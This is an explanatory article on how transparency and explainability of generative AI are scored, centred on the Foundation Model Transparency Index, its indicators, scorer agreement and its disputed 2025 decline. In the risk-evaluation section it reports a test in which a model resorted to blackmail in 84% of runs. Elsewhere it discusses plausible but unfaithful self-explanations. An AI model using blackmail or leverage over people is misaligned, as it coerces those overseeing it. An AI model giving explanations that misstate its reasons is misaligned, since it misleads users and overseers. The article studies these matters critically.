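# Transparency and Explainability Scores for Generative AI: What They Measure and Whether They Are Valid

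## Documenting a system and explaining an output are different tasks

Generative AI systems, such as chatbots built on large language models, produce text, images or other content on request. Their users usually know little about how a company made them or why they gave a particular answer, so researchers have tried to score how open these systems are. Some scores count what the developer has published about a system, such as its training data and test results. Others rate how well an explanation accounts for a single output. Both are called transparency scores, but they measure different things, as a hypothetical case shows.

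Suppose a bank runs a chatbot on its website. The bank bought access to a developer's language model, wrote instructions for it and connected it to a search over the bank's help pages. A customer who has paid a 30-euro fee for an international transfer asks whether she can get the fee back if she cancels. The chatbot replies that the fee is refundable within 14 days, but the fee is never refundable. She cancels, the bank keeps the 30 euros, and she complains.

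Many of the questions she might ask next can be answered from existing records, and the answers are the same for every customer. What text did the developer train the model on? Did anyone test how often it makes up facts, and what did they find? Did the developer intend it for customer service in finance, or advise against that use? Who at the bank approved the chatbot?

She cannot learn from any of those files why she got the answer she did. The search may have fetched an out-of-date help page. It may have fetched the right page, but the word "not" may have had too little effect on the reply. The page may have had no effect, with the model reproducing a pattern from its training text, in which fees like this one are often refunded. Her own wording ("I assume I'd get it back?") may have tipped the reply towards agreement. Or she may have been unlucky, since a chatbot can give different answers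 to the same question. Each cause needs a different fix, and some are the bank's fault while others are the developer's. A published error rate of, say, 4% on factual questions makes her experience unsurprising, but it does not identify the cause.

Explaining an output does not document the system, either. She could have a complete explanation of this one reply and still know nothing about the training data or how many other customers the chatbot has misled.

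### What documents can answer

Documentation is what a developer writes about a system as a whole, including its data, tests, limits and policies. Transparency is the access that the public and other stakeholders have to information about the system and the organisation behind it. A system can be documented without being transparent. As *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) points out, a company may record details internally that never reach its public documents. The bank, for example, might keep an extensive log of chatbot tests and show it to nobody.

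The two main standard formats for documenting a system are the model card and the system card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a one- to two-page record that accompanies a trained model and lists its intended uses, its test results for different groups of people, and its known limits. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced the system card with a prototype for the ranking of Instagram feeds. A system card describes a whole product, because a product may combine several models with other software, and a card for one model does not cover the combination. A footnote in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which covers an image generator, cites both formats as inspirations.

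These documents have since grown much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a blogger's review. The card contains separate tests for made-up facts, questions with a false premise and questions that lack necessary context. But it describes the training data in only a few paragraphs, as a proprietary mixture of public web material, other datasets and synthetic data from other models. Mitchell and colleagues had already conceded in their template that developers might be unable to provide the training-data section in practice, and they did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training methods.

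A bank that built its chatbot on such a model could learn from the card how often the model made up facts on the developer's test questions, but not how the model handles the bank's own fee pages, which the developer has never seen.

### What only an explanation can answer

Explainability is the degree to which someone can get a correct and usable reason for a particular output. Writers disagree about how it relates to transparency. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, treats explainability as one part of transparency, alongside information such as the system's purpose, the origin of its data and the name of whoever is responsible. *Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a University of Jyväskylä review of 63 studies, describes transparency as widely considered a prerequisite for explainability. The bank's case fits neither view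 very well. The developer could publish everything it knows and still have no correct reason for the refund answer, while an engineer with access to the bank's logs might find the reason without the public learning anything. When judging scores, it is safer to treat the two as separate and not take a high score on one as evidence of a high score on the other.

An explanation can also be convincing without being correct. Suppose the customer asks the chatbot for its reason, and it writes that section 4 of the fee policy allows refunds within 14 days. An explanation that a model writes of its own answer is called a self-explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the output. The chatbot's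 explanation is plausible, but it is faithful only if section 4 influenced the reply.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system with an added component that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. This training rewards text that sounds like a person's reason, without tying it to what the model computed. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since faithfulness can have legal consequences. The customer's complaint is a small example. If the bank settles the complaint based on the section 4 explanation, it may rewrite section 4 and leave the real fault uncorrected.

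An explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. For example, "I relied on a help page from 2021" could be a faithful and very useful explanation of a wrong answer. But a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer is dangerous because it makes the error harder to catch. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, cites experiments in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong.

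Plausibility is fairly easy to measure by asking people. Faithfulness is much harder to measure because nobody can observe a model's reasons directly, so researchers use indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such methods, notes that these measures rely on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. It calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

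Part of the difficulty is a matter of logic. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, set it out for decisions about people, and the argument carries over. Let $o$ stand for everything on record (the customer's question, the page the search fetched, the reply) and $z$ for the hidden cause. A theory of what is going on amounts to a rule $q(z \mid o)$ giving the probability of each cause in light of the record. Combining it with the observed frequencies $p(o)$ gives

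$$p_q(o,z) = p(o)\,q(z \mid o).$$

Summing over all possible causes gives $p(o)$ for any choice of $q$. The stale page and the customer's wording can therefore explain the record equally well, and more chat logs of the same kind will not show which explanation is right. Telling them apart requires a further assumption or a new kind of evidence. For example, one could remove the help page, ask the question again many times and see whether the answer changes.

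Explaining an output is harder for a chatbot than for the systems that explanation methods were first developed for, such as classifiers. A classifier assigns a single label from a fixed list. A fraud filter, for example, marks a payment as suspicious or not. The same payment normally gets the same label, and it makes sense to ask which features of the payment led to it. A chatbot's reply may be sixty words long. The model chooses each word partly at random, based on the words before it, so a reply that opens with "Yes" will tend to continue in line with that answer. The reason it said "refundable" may differ from the reason it said "yes". The cause might also lie in retrieval, the step that searches the help pages, or in a tool, such as a lookup of the customer's account.

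*Explainable Generative AI* concludes from this randomness that an explanation should account for the whole range of outputs a system might produce, rather than justify a single output. This is partly right, because if the chatbot gets the fee right in 97 out of 100 attempts, chance is part of the reason the customer was misled. But she is complaining about the one reply she acted on. An explanation that doesn't address that reply does not help her much, even if a good explanation of it has to include how likely it was.

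### What makes a score a measurement

Openness and faithfulness are what measurement theorists call constructs, properties that people can't observe directly and must infer from things they can. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this vocabulary from the social sciences into computing, where researchers tend to confuse a construct with its proxy. The paper starts with the example of measuring a person's height. Each reading is the true height plus an error, $\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$, and if the ruler has no bias, the average of many readings approaches $h$. Averaging gives much less assurance when the thing being measured is a construct. If ten auditors apply the same openness checklist, averaging their scores reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but it can't correct for something important that the checklist omits.

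Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe two stages in turning a construct into a number. In the first, researchers define a loose idea explicitly, choose indicators and decide how to combine them. In the second, they build the instrument, including its scoring rules and instructions to raters. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often skip the first stage, which leaves it unclear what the instrument measures. In a disclosure score, an indicator is a question such as "Does the developer name the sources of its training data?" A composite index adds or weights many indicators to make one number, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does for companies that build large models.

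The weights in a transparency index can change which developer ranks higher. Suppose one developer publishes only its data sources and another publishes only its error rates. They tie if the two items have equal weight, but the second developer wins if error rates count double, even though neither has disclosed anything more. Mukundan and colleagues observe that such choices define what an index represents, so no statistical test can show which weights are right, and they have to be justified by argument.

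Reliability is whether repeated or independent scoring of the same thing gives the same result. Two auditors who read the same system card should mark the same indicators as met. Jacobs and Wallach recall a New York teacher whose effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next, so it probably didn't measure his teaching. Even experts with a careful codebook disagree fairly often. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 specialists answered questions about 445 papers, each introducing a benchmark (a standard test) for language models. For the 46 papers reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Experts also score transparency by reading documents against a list of questions, so similar disagreement is a reasonable concern there.

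Validity is whether a score measures what it is named after and supports how people use it. Jacobs and Wallach argue that validity comes in degrees and needs several kinds of support. A score has content validity if it covers every important aspect of the construct and nothing else. An openness index with no question about known failures would lack content validity, as would a faithfulness score that rewarded good prose.

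Convergent validity is agreement between instruments that claim to measure the same thing. Two faithfulness metrics applied to the same fifty explanations should rank them in roughly the same order. If they don't, at least one is measuring something else. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because instruments can share the same flaw. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It counts arrests instead of crimes, and would probably agree with other tools that do the same. Similarly, two transparency indices that rely on developers' own documents could agree closely even if the documents were wrong.

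A score has predictive validity if it predicts a separate outcome that the construct should help predict. If an explanation of the chatbot's refund answer deserves its high score, someone who reads it should be better at guessing what the chatbot will tell the next customer who asks about a fee.

A score can do well on all of these and still fail when someone puts it to a new use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies to machine learning an account of validity developed by the education researcher Michael Kane. In this account, validity belongs to an interpretation or use of a score, not to the instrument alone. An evaluator states the conclusion they want to draw, works out what must be true for it to follow, and then narrows it to what the evidence supports. An index might be good enough to show that developers as a group disclose little about training data. Fining one developer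 for scoring two points below another would require evidence that a two-point gap is larger than the disagreement between auditors. Wallach and colleagues ask for a higher standard of evidence where the stakes are high.

Mukundan and colleagues show how a conclusion can go beyond the evidence. In their example, an employer has a model that accurately predicts how long people stay in a job. The employer takes a low prediction as a sign of laziness and rejects the applicant, but the model's accuracy supports only the forecast. A transparency score can be misread in the same way. A reader could go from "this developer published 70 of the items" to "this developer is open" to "this developer's chatbot is safe to put in front of customers".

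Writing the argument down makes such gaps easier to see. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about tests of how well people work with AI, includes a table listing the evidence so far and the evidence still missing for each assumption. The table acknowledges that a single test item per area is too few. AI evaluations seldom include this much detail. Only 53.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Those benchmarks mostly test what models can do, but openness is no easier to define than reasoning or harmlessness, so there is little reason to expect that openness scores have been checked more carefully.

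The evidence on transparency and explainability scores comes from very different kinds of work, and each raises a different question. For expert audits of published documents, the question is whether the indicators cover what an outsider needs to know. Recomputing those scores tests whether a second team, or a different set of weights, produces the same ranking. When a rating scale gives a whole system one explainability grade, it is unclear whether the grade reflects any single property.

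Other work deals with particular outputs. Experiments that alter the input or the network can test what caused the refund answer, and experiments on self-explanations can test whether the chatbot's stated reason was among the causes. Scores for source tracing measure whether the fee policy supports the reply, but not whether the policy produced it. In known-answer tests, researchers fix the cause in advance and check whether a metric finds it. Studies of readers test whether the customer, or the employee handling her complaint, makes better decisions with an explanation or a document. Experience with disclosure rules, including legal ones, can indicate what developers do once a score has consequences for them.

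## Expert audits of what developers publish

The best-known audit of AI developers' documents is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). A foundation model is a large, general model that other products, such as a bank's chatbot, are built on. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score each developer's disclosures on the same 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each yes. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which introduced the index, states that the researchers wanted to bring data to a debate that had little of it and to get developers to disclose more. Because they want more disclosure, the researchers help companies improve their disclosures before the scores become final.

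### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, sorts its indicators into three domains. The 34 upstream indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data, the people who label it, computing power and cost. The 30 model indicators cover the model's basic properties, test results and risks, and how the company released it. The 36 downstream indicators cover what happens after release, including who uses the model, which uses the company forbids and how it handles incidents.

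Each indicator has equal weight, so topics with more indicators count for more. Twelve indicators concern how a developer acquires its data and only three concern accountability inside the company (an oversight body, whistleblower protection and commitments to governments), so data acquisition counts four times as much as internal accountability.

For the 2025 edition, the researchers contacted 23 companies. They selected developers of prominent models, seeking some variety in region, company type and model type, and excluded universities, non-profits and companies that had released no foundation model that year. They scored each company on one flagship model. Anthropic's score, for example, is for Claude 4 and does not cover the 319-page system card the company published for later models.

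Seven companies agreed to write their own reports, answering all 100 questions within four to six weeks. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2025) lists them as IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers wrote reports for six more that they considered too important to omit: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Who writes the report considerably affects the score. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part, and they have no score. A company can therefore avoid a low ranking by declining, unless the researchers score it anyway.

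Finding every relevant document is hard. For the six companies without reports of their own, the researchers also ran an AI agent, built on Claude 4, that searched the same kinds of public sources. On average, the agent found relevant information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information they had found on 8. It did best on downstream indicators, where the evidence is scattered across many web pages, and worst on upstream ones, which usually require a close reading of a few long documents. The researchers checked the agent's findings, some of which only looked relevant, and then combined them with their own. Some of these companies may still have scored zero on an indicator only because neither search found the right page.

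Two members of the team then independently score every indicator for every company, producing 1,300 pairs of judgements in 2025. They agreed on about nine in ten and settled the others by discussion. Each company receives its draft scores and has a week to make a first response, and in 2025 many then exchanged emails and met with the team. Companies clarified or corrected an average of 19 disclosures, and scores rose by almost 10 points on average and by 19 for AI21 Labs. The final score therefore reflects what a company will publish when experts ask it to, which may be much more than an outsider could have found on its website beforehand.

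### From a question to a point

The team publishes a report for each company, so readers can see how it awarded each point. Each entry in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* includes a question, a rule for awarding the point, an invented example of a good answer, Anthropic's actual disclosure and a justification for the score.

The third question is about web crawling, in which a program visits web pages and copies them for use as training data. A developer that does this earns the point by disclosing the crawler's name and how websites can opt out, including whether the crawler respects robots.txt, a file in which website owners list the pages crawlers should leave alone. Anthropic's disclosure quotes the Claude 4 system card, which describes a general-purpose crawler that follows robots.txt. The disclosure also cites a help page that explains how site owners can block the crawler.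 The scorers awarded the point, noting that Anthropic gives the crawler's name, ClaudeBot, and explains how it treats robots.txt. The disclosure is useful because a website owner can act on it the same day.

Other entries show how strict the all-or-nothing scoring can be. The indicator on basic model properties requires the types of input and output, the model's size, its components and its architecture. Anthropic got zero because it disclosed the types of input and output but neither size nor architecture. It also got zero for its compute provider. It had named both Google and Amazon as partners for training its models, but the scorers could not tell which had supplied the computing power for Claude Opus 4. On the treatment of data workers, it got zero for describing labour protections but not pay. A reader who sees only the total cannot distinguish these partial answers from no disclosure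 at all.

Other rules are more generous. A developer that says it gives outside researchers no free access earns the point for researcher credits, because it has answered the question. A developer also earns a point if it says its contracts forbid it to reveal what it pays for licensed data. Anthropic called that information proprietary and did not mention a contractual ban, so it did not earn the point, although the public doesn't learn the price in either case.

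The index grades what developers disclose rather than how they behave, and the point for risk evaluation is the clearest example. The evidence for Anthropic's point includes a test scenario in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. A developer that reported 2% would have earned the same point. This is reasonable for a transparency score, and penalising the higher figure would give developers a reason to hide such results.

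### Three editions of results

The average score rose sharply in the second edition and fell almost as sharply in the third.

| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Highest score | Who wrote the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The index team |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies; the index team for six |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition. Much of the improvement came from the new reports, in which companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the team replaced or revised most of the indicators and made several stricter, so the 17-point fall reflects those changes as well as any change in company behaviour. Some companies did stop disclosing information they had published in 2024. OpenAI no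 longer named its compute provider, previously listed as Microsoft Azure, and AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training corpus, previously reported as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The 2025 scores vary widely. IBM got 95, the highest total in any edition, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). Next came Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31), Alibaba (26) and Mistral (18), with Midjourney and xAI last at 14 each. One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 produce the reported mean of 40.69. The results website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), rounds this mean to 41. The Stanford centre has partnerships with several of the companies it scores, including IBM and Google, and the researchers state that these partnerships did not affect the results.

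Developers disclose least about training data. On the five indicators for data properties (size, languages, subject matter, outside access and whether anyone could assemble the same data again), the 13 companies earned an average of 15% of the available points, and eight earned none. They averaged 26% on computing power and 25% on usage data, and none publishes detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. But they averaged 69% on both the release process and acceptable use policies, and all 13 publish terms of use and a log of changes to the model.

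Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose what helps them. Terms of use can support a company's defence in court, while details about training data could help the authors and publishers who are suing AI developers over copyright. Such incentives don't fully explain the pattern, because IBM earned all 34 upstream points while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. But some developers may not be able to match IBM at the same cost. IBM reports spending about $10 million on its Granite 3 8B model, and the developers whose models probably took the most computing power to train are the most secretive about how much they used.

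Test results are an example of disclosure that is less informative than it looks. Twelve of the 13 companies publish results on their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM release the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None discloses train-test overlap, the share of test questions that also appeared in the training data. A model may have memorized answers to questions in its training data, so the published error rate may be too low.

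Companies with similar totals may also disclose quite different things. Google is two points ahead of Amazon, satisfying ten indicators that Amazon does not, while Amazon satisfies eight that Google does not. Weighting the indicators differently could easily reverse their order. Anthropic, which is 11 points ahead of OpenAI, would stay ahead under almost any choice of weights. It satisfies 13 indicators that OpenAI does not, while OpenAI satisfies only two that Anthropic does not, concerning rewards for reporting flaws and the deletion of user data.

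### What the hundred questions leave out

None of the 100 indicators assesses whether an explanation of an output is correct. The closest one covers intermediate tokens, the text some models produce before answering, including the chain of thought. The developer earns the point if end users can see this text. The text need not be faithful, so a developer could earn the point by displaying reasoning that had no influence on the reply.

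Another indicator covers the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. To satisfy it, the developer needs to publish its default prompt for only one of its distribution channels. The bank customer would learn nothing about the bank's instructions or the search that fetched the help page, because the FMTI scores companies that build models, not companies that deploy them.

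The transparency index has gaps even in its coverage of transparency, which, unlike explainability, its name promises to measure. A developer earns the point for a risk taxonomy by listing the risks it considered, and the point for risk evaluation by publishing test results for most of the risks on that list. Because the developer draws up the list, a developer that never considered made-up facts to be a risk could earn both points without testing for them, and the bank would not know.

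The seven indicators on impact have a similar weakness. Six are about who uses the model and through which products: the main internal and external products, the number of users, the split between consumers and businesses, the largest business customers and the largest government contracts. The seventh is about assessing benefits. Harm appears mainly in two indicators elsewhere in the list, on security incidents and misuse incidents, and the customer who lost 30 euros fits neither. Wan and colleagues acknowledge one such omission, that OpenAI gets no credit for publishing considerably more than Anthropic about how its chatbot affects users' mental health.

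In its 2026 report, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, universities and civil society groups, reviews what 13 providers disclose about the impacts of their products. Its scope is narrower than that of the FMTI, which also covers, for example, the water used in a training run and the organisation chart of the team that built the model. The two reviews could reasonably rank the same company differently, since a developer may study the effects of its product in detail while keeping its training data secret.

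Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should choose what to publish by asking who will read it and which decisions it could inform. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope has it as a client, so they are partly arguing for its recommendations. Their example is Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026, which describes misuse that the company disrupted, including a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic publishes these reports to help governments, security teams and other developers recognise similar threats. In the FMTI, such a report would mostly count towards the single indicator on misuse incidents, and a much less detailed report could probably earn the same point.

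The FMTI's results support the idea that audiences matter. By the published totals, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses average 68 points, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers average 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses that build on a model take on some of its risks, so they ask more questions before buying. Amazon is an exception, scoring 39 despite its business customers. If this explanation is right, the bank is in a much better position to demand information than its customer.

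### Openness and transparency

Wan and colleagues distinguish openness from transparency, terms often used interchangeably in discussions of AI. They define openness as public access to at least a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's involvement. A company could release the weights but say almost nothing about how it produced them, or publish a great deal about a model that nobody outside the company can download.

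Writer keeps the weights of its flagship model private and scored 72 for transparency, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba release theirs and scored 32, 31 and 26. Wan and colleagues nevertheless report that openness goes together with transparency, because the five developers with open weights have a higher mean score (50) than the eight with closed weights (35). But the open group's lead comes entirely from IBM and AI21 Labs. The median open developer scored 32 and the median closed developer scored 37, so the typical open developer is, if anything, slightly less transparent. With only 13 companies, neither comparison is strong evidence about developers in general.

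Separate indices measure openness. In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University assessed more than 45 systems on 14 dimensions, including the availability of code, training data and weights, the licence, the documentation and the means of access. They grade each dimension as open, partial or closed, so a half-complete disclosure can earn partial credit where the FMTI would give it zero. Their index also focuses more on access to a system's components than on facts about them. A developer that reports the size of its training data earns an FMTI point, for example, even if outsiders can't inspect the data. The openness index doesn't cover usage policies or whistleblower protection, which concern the company rather than the model.

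Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found that many systems their makers call open source are open only in their weights, with little or no information about the training data. They object to calling a system open because of any single feature. The FMTI is less exposed to this problem because releasing the weights directly earns only one point out of 100.

That one point may undervalue open weights for anyone who wants to explain a model's answers. A researcher with DeepSeek's weights can change parts of the network and see whether a particular answer changes. Writer's disclosures about cost and energy, however complete, do not allow that experiment. In this respect, DeepSeek has given outsiders a better way to find out why its model produces a given answer, despite its lower score.

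### What is public and what is true

An audit of documents can establish that a company has made a public statement. How far it can establish that the statement is true depends on the indicator. Wan and colleagues identify six indicators based on things the public can see directly, including released weights, terms of use and change logs. Anyone can check that weights are available by downloading them, for instance. Outsiders can check a few other disclosures with some effort. For example, a website owner can use server logs to see whether ClaudeBot avoids the pages that robots.txt disallows.

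Most upstream disclosures are much harder to check. The developer Writer reports spending 7 to 8 million on its model, but the scorers had no access to its accounts. Even an accurate figure may need interpretation. Meta reports in its model card that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent by one accounting method and zero by another, which counts the clean energy Meta matches to its electricity use. Both figures can be correct, but a reader who sees only one could badly misjudge the model's footprint.

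A public statement is useful even before anyone has verified it. If contrary evidence turns up later, customers, journalists and regulators can hold the company to a specific claim, which they couldn't do if it had disclosed nothing.

Developers can earn a point with little evidence, as the indicator on model dependencies shows. It covers whether they disclose building a new model from an existing one or training it on another model's outputs. In Stanford CRFM's report, Anthropic states that it develops its models independently and does not derive them from other frontier models. The entry lists no source for this, but the scorers awarded the point, as their rule allows. Testing the claim would probably require access to the training data. When asked whether any third party has such access, Anthropic answered that the information is proprietary.

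## Whether disclosure scores hold up when recomputed

A second team could accept every disclosure as true and still get different FMTI totals, because it might read a passage differently, find other documents or ask other questions. Differences in reading probably change a company's total by only a point or two, while who gathers the information and which questions are asked can change it by tens of points.

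### Agreement between scorers

In 2025, the index team's paired scorers agreed on 89.4% of their 1,300 judgements. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two people who each answered yes at random 40% of the time would still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa is a standard statistic that corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect.

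Wan and colleagues report the raw agreement but not kappa. To estimate it, assume that each scorer awarded points at the final average rate, 40.69%. The probability that both say yes by chance, plus the probability that both say no, is then

$$p_e = 0.4069^2 + 0.5931^2 \approx 0.517.$$

Kappa is the scorers' agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.894 - 0.517}{1 - 0.517} \approx 0.78.$$

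The true kappa may be slightly lower, because the scorers made these judgements before companies replied to their draft scores, when the average total was about 31. At that average, chance agreement rises to 0.57 and kappa falls to 0.75. Raw agreement was about 85% in the 2023 and 2024 editions, and their final averages give kappas of roughly 0.68 and 0.70. All of these are well above the 0.52 that Bean and colleagues' reviewers reached on benchmark papers, probably because the FMTI's questions are narrower and each has a written rule.

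Scorers also agree easily when a company discloses very little. A scorer who gave Midjourney no points would match its final score on 86 of the 100 indicators.

The 138 remaining disagreements, about 11 per company, are enough to affect close rankings. If another pair of scorers had settled each one at random, with equal odds either way, a company's total would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points ($\sqrt{10.6 \times 0.25}$), and the gap between two companies would have a standard deviation of about 2.3. A second scoring could easily erase Google's two-point lead over Amazon, but not IBM's 23-point lead over Writer.

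This estimate covers only differences between colleagues who read the same prepared report. They may share an interpretation that outsiders would reject, and neither can give credit for a document missing from the report. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggested that future editions might use scorers from outside the research team, but the 2025 edition again used team members.

### Who gathers the information

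The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports the index team wrote averaged 25. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. A company can report facts, such as an organisation chart, that no search would have found. And a company that declines to write a report may be more secretive in general.

To separate the two, they looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something the team could find on its own: code, model weights, a change log, terms of use, intermediate tokens and documentation for responsible use. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5. The gap is 18 percentage points, compared with 29 for the whole index, which suggests that writing the report accounts for part of the difference in overall scores.

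But this comparison is weaker than it looks, because all 13 companies publish a change log and terms of use. On the other four indicators, companies with their own reports average 2.6 (65%) and those without average 1.5 (38%), a gap about as wide as for the whole index. Perhaps the companies without their own reports really do disclose less, but four indicators and 13 companies are too few to tell.

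The scores for AI21 Labs are better evidence. The index scored the company's model Jurassic-2 on the same 100 questions in both 2023 and 2024. In 2023 the index team searched for the information itself and gave 25 points. Six months later the company wrote the report and got 75. About half of those 75 points relied on information that AI21 had not published before. The other half is still more than 25, so the team's search probably missed some documents, unless AI21 published them in the months between.

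Writing a report does not guarantee a large rise in score. Over the same period, OpenAI gained one point for GPT-4 and Meta gained six for Llama 2. Across the 14 companies in the 2024 edition, new disclosures added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of the 21-point rise since 2023.

Some of the 2024 gains came from clarifications that revealed little. The average score for data labour, which covers the people who label and write training data, rose from 17% to 50%, partly because three developers stated that they used no data workers from outside their organisation. Without those three, the average was 36%.

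Companies' replies to their draft scores also raised those scores by an average of 9.7 points in 2025, about six times the standard deviation estimated above for disagreements between scorers. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a company's score depends considerably on how much effort it puts into the process.

The right total depends on whose access matters. The 2024 paper has a footnote on whether information is really public if a systematic search fails to find it. A bank choosing a model can read the finished report and ask the developer further questions, so the higher total may suit it. A customer looking through the developer's website is closer to the index team's position in 2023, with much less time to search.

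### The fall from 58 to 41

These effects make it hard to interpret the main result of the 2025 edition, a fall in the average score from 58 to 41. Since 2024, the team had changed most of the questions and many of the companies, and it had gone back to writing some of the reports itself. Stanford HAI nevertheless announced the results under the title *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Fifty-five were new, and the team made the other 36 by revising, splitting or merging old ones. Some changes made points harder to earn. A company used to get a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as vague as "text generation", but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to earn, such as asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. Nobody has scored the same disclosures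 under both sets of questions, so the net effect on scores is unknown.

The change of companies is easier to quantify. The five that left the index after 2024 had averaged about 63 points that year. The four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The published totals allow fairer comparisons:

| Companies compared | Mean 2024 | Mean 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
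| The nine in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

Comparing only the companies scored in both years removes about two-thirds of the fall, and keeping only those that also wrote their own reports both times removes nearly all of it. The last row leaves out Anthropic and Mistral, though, and some of Mistral's 37-point drop was real, because the index scored Mistral for an open-weights model in 2024 and a closed-weights model in 2025.

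The average also hides large differences among the seven companies. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other five lost between 2 and 29. The median change was a loss of six points, so the typical company did score lower, though it is unclear whether the test was harder.

Wan and colleagues also compared what the same companies disclosed on the nine unchanged indicators. They give examples instead of a separate score for the nine, so this comparison can't measure the overall trend. But their examples, from these and other indicators, include clear cases of companies disclosing less. In 2024, Meta reported training its model on 16,000 Nvidia chips. For Llama 4, it gives the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions. OpenAI's 2025 documentation contains much less than its earlier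 documentation about how reviewers and automated filters detect misuse and when the company suspends or bans a user.

A disclosure can also become vaguer without affecting the score. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had used 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025 it reported "about 1,500 processors", split roughly 60:40.

The evidence therefore supports specific claims well, such as that OpenAI no longer names its compute provider, but it poorly supports the claim that developers in general became 17 points less transparent in a year.

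### EleutherAI's re-scoring of BLOOM-Z

Outsiders have re-scored at least one FMTI result in detail. In October 2023, the month the first edition appeared, EleutherAI, a non-profit that releases open language models, published a critique by Nathan Lambert and three co-authors. They gave 85 points to BLOOM-Z, a multilingual model from the open research collaboration BigScience. The index had given BLOOM-Z 53, one point behind the leader, Meta.

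*How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023) appears to be an earlier version of the critique, with a score of 87. In EleutherAI's version, the critics acknowledge that they made a scoring mistake in a previous text by overlooking the point the index awards for downloadable weights.

They were not neutral either. They state that they took part in the BLOOM-Z project or belong to institutions that did, and three of the model's 19 authors were affiliated with EleutherAI.

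Some of the disagreements behind the 32 extra points are about facts. The index team gave no point for the owner of the computers that trained BLOOM-Z, although the model's paper names it. In EleutherAI's view, the team also gave too little credit for the extensive data documentation that the model card links to. Other disagreements are about the rules. BLOOM-Z's licence restricts how people may use the model, but the scorers did not accept it as a usage policy, which EleutherAI estimates lowered the score by at least seven points.

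EleutherAI also argues that more than ten of the questions make no sense for a model that people download and run themselves. The makers of such a model can't know how many people it affects or in which industries, and finding out would mean monitoring users without their consent.

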